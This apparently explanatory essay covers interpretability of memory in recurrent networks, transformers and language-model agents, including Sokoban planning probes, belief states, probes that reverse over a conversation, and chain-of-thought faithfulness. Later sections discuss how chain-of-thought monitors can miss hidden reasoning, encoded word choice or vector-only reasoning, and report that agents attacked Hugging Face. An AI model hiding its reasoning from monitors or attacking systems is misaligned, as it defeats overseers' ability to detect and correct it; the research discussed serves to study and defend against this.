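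| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Under XOR, both histories end with the input 0, but the bit is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The same policy therefore presses the button at the end of the second history but not at the end of the first.

Suppose we don't know which rule the system uses, and we have only a snapshot from the end of 1, 0, 0. The bit is 1 under either rule, so we can't tell them apart from the snapshot. Recording every step of that run wouldn't help, because the rules differ only when the bit is already 1 and another 1 arrives, which never happens in that run. The sequence 1, 1, 0 includes this case, and it ends at 0 under XOR and at 1 under OR. We could also intervene by setting the bit to 1 and then giving an input of 1.

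The update rule also determines what the bit means. Under XOR, a stored 1 means that the number of 1s so far is odd, while under OR it means that there has been at least one. A probe trained on histories with at most one 1 would be equally accurate under either description.

A single bit of memory has only four combinations of state and input to check, but twenty bits have over a million states, and we would have to try each one with every input. For larger memories, we need to read a general rule from the weights or find a pattern in how the memory changes.

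### A memory that only grows

A transformer's update rule, *U*, only appends to the KV cache. To compute a new token's keys and values, the model must attend to the earlier ones at nearly every layer, so *U* involves almost the whole model.

When a cache keeps everything, a researcher can go back to the keys and values of any earlier token, whereas the earlier inputs can't be recovered from the single bit. But a full cache also allows the model to delay computation. A transformer that receives 1, 1, 0 can keep all three inputs and compute whether the number of 1s is odd only when a later token requires it. Until then, its memory may contain nothing that corresponds to the XOR bit.

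A snapshot also covers a smaller share of the network's memory as the text grows. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream after one layer holds 768 numbers for the latest token, while the key-value cache for a full context of 1,024 tokens holds about 18.9 million.

### Where the memory settles

A recurrent network's state has a fixed size, so it can stop changing or return to an earlier value. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, used this to work out how small recurrent networks remember things. They wrote the update rule as dx/dt = F(x), where *x* lists the activations of all the units and *F* gives how fast and in what direction they change. A *fixed point* is a state where *F* is zero, so the network stays there until something disturbs it.

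Even one unit can store a bit in this way. Suppose its state *x* changes at the rate dx/dt = x − x³, which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Near each of these points we can *linearise* the equation, which means replacing the curve with its tangent line there, whose slope is 1 − 3x². At −1 and 1 the slope is −2, so a small displacement *d* changes at the rate −2*d* and dies away. These two points are *attractors* and can store the two values of the bit. At 0 the slope is +1, so a small displacement grows. If an input pushes the state from −1 to 0.1, the state continues to 1 by itself and the bit has flipped, but if the input pushes it only to −0.1, it returns to −1.

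With many units, a displacement may shrink in some directions and grow in others. A fixed point of this kind is a *saddle*, and we are unlikely to find one by simply running the network, because the state drifts away from it. Sussillo and Barak instead minimised

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(x) \rVert^2$$

which is zero only at fixed points, starting from many states that the network had passed through. They also looked for slow points, where *q* is small but not zero and the network barely moves.

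Their first network had 1,000 units and stored three bits. Pulses on three inputs set each bit to +1 or −1. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles that lay between memories and had one unstable direction. When the researchers increased a pulse in small steps, the state came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other memory, as in the one-unit example. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

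A second network, with 200 units, produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. The network's state travelled around a loop with a fixed point in the middle. The linearised rule at that point predicted the wave's frequency well, even though the loop was some distance from it.

The third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to remember two continuous values. It used a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where each position represented a pair of values. The state drifted along the sheet, but far too slowly to matter during the task. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with a series of linear rules, each taken from the nearest slow point. These rules closely reproduced how the network stored a new pulse (mean squared error 0.0067) but were less accurate at moving the previous pulse into second place (0.074).

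An analysis like this depends on including the right inputs. If we hold the input at 0, XOR and OR both leave the bit alone, so they have the same two fixed points. They differ only when we hold the input at 1, where OR settles at 1 and XOR keeps flipping the bit. The method also doesn't transfer directly to a transformer, because a growing cache never returns to an earlier state. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones. We can also know where a memory settles without knowing how to read it, and the onion codes showed that reading it can be difficult even in small recurrent networks.

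### A plan in the memory

Sokoban is a much harder task, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network called DRC that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner or simulator. DRC solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move. We would expect that from a planner, but it might also come from complicated rules of thumb.

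The network has three layers and runs through them three times for each move. Researchers call each run a *tick*. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, arranged in the same grid as the board.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. Each probe used only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the memory contained information about future moves that was not easy to extract from the current position. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

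When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In others, the network first formed a route that looked promising but was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one.

To measure how the plans improved, they also made the network stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans matched its later moves better as the ticks went by. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the update rule working on the memory. The network began to benefit from extra time at about the stage of training when probes could decode its plans well.

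To test whether the network followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory at squares along the short route, and added the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They did this on 200 levels with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box, and compared the results with those for random directions of similar size:

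| Layer changed | Player's route, probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions often worked about a third of the time, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the short route. This is a concern for the boxes in layer 1, but the differences in layer 3 are much too large for disruption to explain. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded plan also changed to the long route, as it should if the network had formed a new plan.

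Planning in Sokoban doesn't require memory, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with no recurrence. But *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports that recurrent networks did better than non-recurrent ones in every setting it compared, using roughly the same amount of computation, presumably because they don't have to plan from scratch on every move.

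### How the network builds the plan

The probes showed what was in the memory, but most of the evidence about how the network searched came from looking at examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read part of the update rule from the weights of another DRC network.

They examined the network's *channels*. A channel is a map of the board made up of one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for every square. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 describe future paths. For example, a "box right" channel is active at the squares from which the network will push a box to the right. Another 16 mostly hold the next move or the positions of objects. They found no clear meaning in the remaining 21.

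Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later ones. If two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done, then a short-term channel takes it over. Someone who looked only at the short-term channels would miss the second push.

To test whether these channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from the previous step and recomputed their values from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The reduction was 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random and 10.5% for the 37 channels that aren't path channels.

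The update rule uses small tables of weights called *kernels*, which compute a square's new value from that square and its neighbours. Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has to reach a target on square 5, so the correct plan is "push right" on squares 1 to 4. In a simplified version of what Taufeeque and colleagues found, one set of kernels detects the box and the target and activates "push right" on squares 1 and 4. Other kernels then extend the plan by one square from each end, to squares 2 and 3, where the two halves meet. The kernels for turning corners are weaker, so the network extends the plan in a straight line until it can't go further.

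Walls produce negative values in the path channels, and the kernels that extend a plan also spread these values back along it. A route that leads into a wall therefore fades from the end, and another can take its place. The researchers made the negative values positive, which stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels for different directions also suppress one another on the same square, so a slightly stronger plan soon eliminates the others. When the researchers removed the weights that connect two such channels, both plans stayed active.

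The update rule helped explain why the network usually takes the shortest route, which a finished plan would not reveal. Training had penalised the network slightly for every step, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels don't record length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two halves meet first. To test this, the researchers started the network's memory with two unfinished plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each two squares from completion. The network took the longer route. When they left the longer plan three squares from completion and the shorter plan two, it took the shorter route.

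The update rule also explained why the network failed on boards much larger than those used in training. The plan's activations faded before its two halves could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, compared with 15 before. Much larger increases could make the activations chaotic.

This is probably the best case so far of researchers using policy and memory together to partly recover a form of planning that nobody programmed. They found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random weights, so the result was not an accident of one training run. But they don't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player or an obstacle by one square sometimes changes the plan. DRC was also unusually convenient to study because its memory has the same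 layout as the board, whereas researchers have no comparable guide to where to look in a language model's cache.

### Beliefs about a hidden source

A Sokoban player can see the whole board, but a language model has to infer what is going on from earlier text, so it would be useful for its activations to summarise the evidence so far. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes the ideal summary as the smallest one that contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. Several fields have arrived at this definition independently.

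For simple sources of text, we can work out the ideal summary exactly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that repeats three steps forever: it produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. A reader who joins partway through doesn't know which step comes next. The reader's *belief state* is the list of probabilities for the three steps, and each new token *x* changes it from η to

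$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The table *T* gives the probability that the source produces *x* and moves from one step to another. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

At first each step has a probability of one third. If the reader sees a 0, it was twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random one. If a 1 follows, the first 0 must have been the fixed one, so the reader knows that a random token comes next. But if the reader sees 1 and then 0, two possibilities remain:

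| Tokens seen | Probability that the next step is fixed 0, fixed 1, random | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |

Both belief states give the same prediction for the next token and differ only in their predictions for later tokens, so you couldn't tell from the reader's next prediction which state the reader was in.

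Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from two other sources and looked for belief states in the residual stream. One source had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, and together the points formed a fractal. A linear map from the 64-dimensional activations recovered this fractal, including on held-out data. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map had not forced the activations into the expected shape.

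The other source repeatedly produced two random bits followed by their XOR. It had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). No single layer represented the belief states well, so a snapshot of one layer would have missed much of the structure. The researchers found the belief states only when they combined the activations of all the layers.

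Shai and colleagues did not test how the transformers update their beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, also using transformers trained on simple sources. Attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel, so it can't apply the update formula one token at a time. The researchers adapted the formula to this constraint and could then predict the attention patterns and the geometry of the activations in detail. Their results provide evidence about the update rule as well as the state in these small models.

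The approach needs a source whose hidden states are known. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and they note that ordinary language would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has. A language model would therefore have to store a compressed summary, and nobody knows what it would leave out. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies one way a model could save space, by representing a source as several separate parts. A transformer can also predict perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, as one with hand-set weights does for the XOR source.

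### When a direction changes its meaning

The belief-state studies used one fixed linear map for every position in the text. But during a conversation with a large language model, what a direction in the model's activations represents may change.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers. They gave the model yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" with each answer in turn, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the answer. The probe worked well when there was no earlier conversation. After a short exchange in which the user said it was "opposite day", the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

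The probe might have been detecting what the model was supposed to say, so the researchers trained a new one that also had to be right on opposite day. They then replayed a published conversation about AI consciousness and one about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe stayed roughly accurate for general questions, but its scores for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed. The model's answers changed in much the same way. After the chakra conversation, the model's accuracy on questions about that topic fell from 77.8% to 0%, but it still got 95% of the general questions right.

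Lampinen and colleagues think it is more likely that the representations follow the role the model is playing than that the model had come to believe the claims. Gemma had not written either conversation. When the researchers used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the scores went back and forth with each side's turn. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect than conversations, and a smaller model with 4 billion weights showed little change.

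According to *Representations in Motion* (2026), Park and colleagues found that a model's representations of concepts shift towards the structure that the context specifies. Lampinen and colleagues describe a case where a model given text from a random walk on a grid comes to represent that grid.

A probe's output can reverse even if the network still stores enough information to recover the truth. In an invented example, let *v* be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let *r* be +1 normally and −1 when the model is playing someone who is wrong about the topic. Suppose the network stores *r* and the product *s* = *v* × *r*. A probe trained on *s* when *r* is +1 detects true answers perfectly, but it is wrong every time when *r* is −1. Increasing *s* would push the model towards true answers when *r* is +1 and towards false ones when *r* is −1. Lampinen and colleagues found that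 the same intervention can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, though not always.

In this example, someone who also read *r* could recover the truth, because *v* = *s* × *r*. No linear probe could recover it, for the same reason that none can detect whether exactly one of two activations is 1. But Lampinen and colleagues did not establish what causes the reversals in Gemma, and the cause may be quite different.

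A probe trained in other contexts can therefore be confidently wrong, which is a serious problem if it is used as a lie detector. Checking it during the conversation with a few questions whose answers are known might not help, because the probe would still have seemed to work on the general questions when it was already wrong about the topic under discussion. Training on more varied contexts might help, but adding opposite day to the training data was not enough. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder label based on short texts may no longer fit late in a long conversation.

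The study covered only a few conversations and concepts. It also measured the probe's scores after the model had received an answer, so it does not show that these representations caused the model's own answers. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a direction always keeps its meaning, but not to estimate how often meanings change in ordinary use.

### Is it enough to explain the update rule?

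Memory may make a complete account of a network impossible. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁴ different texts of just three tokens. Each may leave the memory in a different state, and the same activation may mean different things in different states.

But we don't have to explain the histories one by one. OR covers infinitely many histories in four cases. If an account has the right starting state, and its update rule is right for every state and input, then it gives the right state after every step, however long the history. The policy then gives the actions. This is a good reply to the claim that memory makes a full account impossible in principle. In Sokoban, a few kinds of kernel explain much of the planning across an enormous number of positions.

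In practice, an account of a large network will be approximate, and its errors can build up. An account that gets each update right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake has a 67% chance of still being right after 40 steps. Whether it recovers depends on the network's dynamics. In the one-unit memory, errors shrink when the unit is near 1 or −1, so a rough account can predict for a long time which value the unit will hold. Errors grow when the unit is near 0, and mistaking 0.001 for −0.001 is enough to predict the wrong value.

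Even when we know a system's exact update rule, we may have no quick way to predict what it will do, as with the Game of Life. Attractors are useful partly because we can use them to predict where the memory will end up without following every step.

To understand a network with memory, we seem to need to explain only its state and its update rule. For a language model, explaining the update rule is most of the work, because the rule involves nearly the whole network, and researchers have explained such rules in detail only for much smaller systems. Even with the rule explained, close decisions may remain hard to predict. The Sokoban network chooses between plans in a way that turns a small advantage into a complete win, which may be one reason why moving an obstacle by a single square sometimes changes its plan.

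## What changes when the memory is outside the network?

The recurrent networks and transformers described so far kept their memory in their own activations. Many programs built on language models also keep some memory in files, web pages and long transcripts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language-model agent consists of a model and a *harness*, an ordinary program that controls what the model reads and what happens to the text it writes.

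The harness puts the instructions and the record of earlier steps into the model's context, and the model writes text. If the text asks for a tool, such as a web search or a file editor, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task is finished. Many harnesses also let the agent save notes, which the harness loads at the start of later sessions.

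When a session ends, the harness can throw away the KV cache and every other activation, and the weights haven't changed. A later session can then learn about the earlier one only from notes, files and other changes to the outside world.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, describe an agent with an update rule and a policy, much like the two equations for a network with memory, and add a third rule for the environment. In similar notation:

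$$e_{t+1} = E(e_t, a_t)$$

Here *e* is the state of the environment, such as a website, and *a* is the agent's action. *E* depends on the website's programmers and its other users, so the network's weights don't determine it.

### A refund refused on Wednesday

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop. Ms Lee bought a kettle in June and wants her money back.

| Step | New text in the context | What the agent does |
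|---|---|---|
| 3, Monday | The order database does not respond | Saves a note: "Order database down. Use the March export." |
| 13, Wednesday | The note and a new list of refund requests | Opens the March export |
| 41, Wednesday | The export has no order from Ms Lee | Refuses the refund |

The database was working again by Monday afternoon, but nobody updated the note.

A perfect account of the forward passes at step 41 might show that certain attention heads carried "no order" to the position where the model chose between paying and refusing. That account would be correct, but the same heads would do the same thing for somebody who had never bought a kettle. To explain the mistake, we need to know why the agent was searching an old file. It was doing so because of a note from 38 steps earlier, and the forward passes that produced the note had no information about Ms Lee.

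We can test this explanation by restoring the situation at the start of Wednesday and running the agent several times with the note and several times without it. We need repeated runs because a model's output is partly random. If the agent refused the refund in 19 of 20 runs with the note and in 1 of 20 without it, we could be fairly confident that the note was a cause. This test works like activation patching, except that we change a line of text instead of the network's activations.

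### Do explanations of the steps add up?

Two papers argue that methods developed for single predictions are not enough for agents. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small early error can spread through all the tasks that depend on it. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should explain the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and observations.

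Chaduvula and colleagues compared two approaches on benchmarks in which agents handle airline customers' requests or look things up on the web. The first used SHAP and LIME, two standard methods that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. These methods ranked features consistently on an ordinary classification task. For the agents, they showed which broad aspects of behaviour, such as recovering from errors, tended to go with success, but could not reliably identify what went wrong in a particular run.

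In the second approach, a language model read the log of each run and marked which rules of good behaviour the agent had broken. The model wasn't told whether the run had succeeded. Lapses in keeping track of the situation were 2.7 times as common in unsuccessful runs as in successful ones. This doesn't establish that the lapses made the runs fail, since a difficult task could cause both.

The comparison is good evidence that logs are useful, but it does not test whether mechanistic explanations can account for a trajectory. Chaduvula and colleagues say they did not aim to explain the models' internals. They also think explanations of single steps can help if researchers record which actions were available and find a way to combine the explanations across steps. Both papers call for new methods, which suggests that the researchers think the problem can be solved.

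Nothing about a trajectory seems to rule out an explanation in principle. As with a network's internal memory, correct accounts of the steps add up to a correct account of the whole, although the steps now include tool calls and the environment's responses. No account of the network alone could explain why the database went down, so the explanation should include the database and trace causes across the steps.

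This is hard, however. A run of 200 steps with 500 tokens each involves 100,000 forward passes, and researchers have to decide which to examine. They can rerun a saved prompt, but they can't return a live website to last Monday's state. Even a correct chain of 100,000 local explanations would be a poor answer to why Ms Lee didn't get her refund, because the useful answer is that the agent trusted an out-of-date note.

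### Otto's notebook

Is such a note part of the agent's thinking, or only something that influences it? In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked a similar question about people. They imagined two people, Inga and Otto, who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere.

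Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. Their general principle was that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. They counted Otto's notebook because he always has it with him, can easily consult it, and trusts it automatically, which isn't true of everything people write down.

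The refund agent's note seems to meet these conditions, because the harness loads it in every session and the agent acts on it without checking. A web page the agent reads only once would not meet them. If Clark and Chalmers are right and the agent has beliefs at all, it may have believed the database was down even on Tuesday, when the agent wasn't running.

Other philosophers, notably Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, replied that a thing can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. The comparison with Otto is also imperfect because Otto still has a mind when he loses his notebook, whereas between sessions the agent consists only of stored weights, a program and some files. In Beckmann and Butlin's terms, the Monday and Wednesday sessions are two virtual instances that share a note. They are more like colleagues on successive shifts than like one forgetful man.

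Either way, we can't explain the refusal without the note. Someone who examines only the network's activations misses part of the agent's thinking if the notes belong to that thinking, and only some of its causes if they don't.

### The search box that wasn't there

Aghzal and colleagues tried standard interpretability tools on a real agent failure, in which a web agent tries to use something that isn't on the page. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on live websites. At each step, the harness gave the model a list of the available actions, and the researchers counted any action not on the list as a hallucination. In 300 episodes, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were hallucinated.

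In one example, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. It tried to type into a search box, but none was listed. It could have clicked "Shop" instead. The model often seemed to have chosen a strategy, such as searching, that the page didn't support.

A linear probe could partly predict these mistakes before the model had written anything. Its *AUC* on new episodes was 0.80, which means that if we pick one hallucinated and one valid action at random, the probe gives the hallucinated one the higher score 80% of the time. Steering the activations along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of hallucinations and turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinations. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of hallucinations would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. (An action counts as valid if it is on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task.)

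But when the researchers changed the list from JSON, a common data format, to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering had much less effect. The probe's direction had therefore captured something about how the harness presented the list as well as about hallucination.

They had less success finding the parts responsible. Their best combination of changes amplified all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the output of three feedforward parts, but it corrected only 8.9% of hallucinations. Making a single feedforward part ten times as strong could cause errors, but these looked like gibberish rather than plausible requests for a search box. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text found no features clearly connected to the mistakes.

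Memory also complicated patching. When the researchers added noise to the list of actions the model could choose from, it often still chose the right one, because it had used the same page element earlier and could copy it from the record of its past actions. Such copying was possible in about half of the valid steps. So even the input the model relied on varied from step to step.

Patching also needs two runs that differ in one controlled way. To create such pairs, the researchers removed the agent's chosen action from the list, but this led to a hallucination in only 38% of cases. After one step, the runs were too different to compare because the agent had taken a different action and received a different page.

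These results cover one small model and one kind of mistake, and better methods may do more. But the tools could detect many of the mistakes and prevent most of them without showing how the model made them. That might be enough for someone who only wanted a more reliable agent, as long as the format stayed the same.

### What can an agent afford to forget?

Agents' records get long, and much of the text is reasoning about decisions that the agent has already carried out. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested whether the harness can delete it. After each step, a second model scored every paragraph of the agent's reasoning by how predictable its words were. The harness then removed the most predictable 80% of the paragraphs but kept all actions and tool results. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, attempted 260 office and computing tasks:

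| Type of task | Number | Score with all reasoning | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Office | 50 | 0.818 | 0.776 |
| Security | 60 | 0.478 | 0.707 |
| Web | 70 | 0.721 | 0.699 |
| All | 260 | 0.699 | 0.718 |

The average score rose slightly, and the agent processed 25.5% less input. But the higher score came entirely from the security tasks. On the other 200 tasks, the average fell from about 0.765 to 0.721. The results may vary a lot with the choice of tasks, because on a subset of 20 web tasks the same method raised the score from 0.585 to 0.780.

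Deleting a random 10% of the agent's reasoning tokens reduced the total input by 60.5%, but deleting 20% reduced it by only 44.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to changes in the agent's later decisions, which affect how many more steps it takes.

Their more interesting proposal is that an agent needs its earlier reasoning until the conclusions are recorded elsewhere, such as in a file. They examined 265 points in the agent's runs. When the reasoning contained a plan or conclusion not yet recorded elsewhere, the agent later had to replan, reason further or work something out again in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% otherwise. Within the same task, the difference was about 20 percentage points, but its size is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1 to 37).

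Some small interventions fit this proposal. In one office task, deleting all the reasoning lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675, but keeping only the latest reasoning preserved the score. Once the agent had saved the relevant code to disk, deleting the reasoning no longer affected the score, although the agent produced about two and a half times as much new reasoning. In another test, the researchers hid an error message the agent had already seen, and in all nine runs the agent reran a command and got the same error.

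Wang and colleagues also used probes and patching, but on a different model that read the agent's record. Those results show how that model responded to the text, not what happened inside the agent. The interventions are better evidence about the agent. They suggest that the information an agent depends on can move from its reasoning to a file or an error message, so we have to track it from one place to the next to explain what the agent does.

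### Does the model write down its real reasons?

Much external memory is in ordinary language, so researchers can search, edit and replay it without first finding a feature or an alignment map. External memory includes the *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes while working on a problem and can read back in later steps.

Companies use this text to monitor their agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

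But a readable explanation may not be *faithful*, meaning it may not describe the process that produced the output. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this can happen. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in the exact choice or order of its words. In an extreme example of the second case, researchers in 2024 trained small transformers to solve two hard problems by writing rows of meaningless dots before the answer. The transformers could not solve them without the dots.

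One way to test faithfulness is to give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each of which pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. A judge, itself a language model, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate varied from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

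| What the hint claims | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

These rates don't show that newer models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its earlier score, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was different. Classifying the same 10,276 cases another way gave an average of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case it had no influence for them to acknowledge.

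The difference between a model's reasoning and its final answer was much larger. A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

Hint tests measure whether a model's chain of thought leaves out one known influence, so a chain of thought can fail the test and still contain steps that the model used. Davies and Bearman also warn that developers who penalize certain content in the chain of thought may teach a model to hide its bad intentions without changing its behaviour.

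### Which sentences matter?

Researchers can also change the written steps to see which ones affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by removing one sentence at a time from their reasoning. The models had to judge the sentiment of film reviews or solve school mathematics problems. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. Some models trained specifically to reason depended much more on the order and content of their steps.

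A sentence can matter when the model writes it even if deleting it later doesn't change the answer. Suppose a model writes "6 × 7 = 42" and then "42 + 5 = 47". If we delete the first sentence, the second still gives 47, so the answer stays the same. Some tasks also need no written reasoning. Most models could probably judge a film review immediately, so the sentences had little to contribute.

*Resampling* avoids the first problem. In 2025, Paul Bogdan and colleagues had a model continue its reasoning 100 times from a given point. They compared the final answers that followed a particular sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. If the model reached the right answer in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 45% of those without it, for example, the sentence would raise the success rate by 35 percentage points. Since the model writes a new continuation each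 time, no later sentence depends on one that has been removed. The sentences that mattered most were typically those in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step.

This is stronger evidence that a written step influences the answer, but it doesn't show that the words mean to the model what they mean to us. For example, if a model hid information in its choice of words, resampling could show that a sentence mattered but still mislead a reader about why. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning would help test for this, because it should remove the hidden information.

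### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Researchers have also built models that can reason without writing text. When a model writes out a chain of thought, it reduces its final vector at each step to a single token. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 15.6 bits. The vector that produced it has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits if each is stored in 16 bits. Much of this capacity may go unused, and the KV cache also passes information to later steps, but reducing the vector to a token still discards a lot.

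In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model to skip this reduction and use its final vector directly as the next input. A *looped transformer* instead sends the vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token. It can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more of its reasoning between tokens.

Davies and Bearman report that no developer has been confirmed to use a leading model that reasons entirely in vectors, though the efficiency gains could make this attractive. They also quote OpenAI's September 2026 statement that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses looped transformers, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to Fortune, several safety experts worried less about this model than about the precedent, because other companies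 might extend the technique until nobody could read the reasoning at all.

Researchers could still record the vectors, probe them and alter them, as they did with the Sokoban network's unwritten plans. But if a general-purpose model reasoned about refunds in this way, they would have no game board to help them work out where to look, and they might not know what a plan should look like.

Suppose the refund agent had stored its Monday note as a vector instead of as text. We could still erase the vector on Wednesday and find that this made the agent pay Ms Lee. But we would then have to work out that the vector meant "the database is down", which anyone could have read in the written note.

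## What has been recovered in practice, and how far can it be trusted?

Tools for reading an agent's vectors are useful only if we know roughly how often they are wrong. Researchers have now tested their methods on practical tasks, often against alternatives that need fewer resources.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported how well sparse autoencoders detect whether a chatbot user intends harm. The team trained several classifiers on a language model's activations, then tested them on prompts unlike those in the training data, including jailbreaks, which people write to get around a model's safety training.

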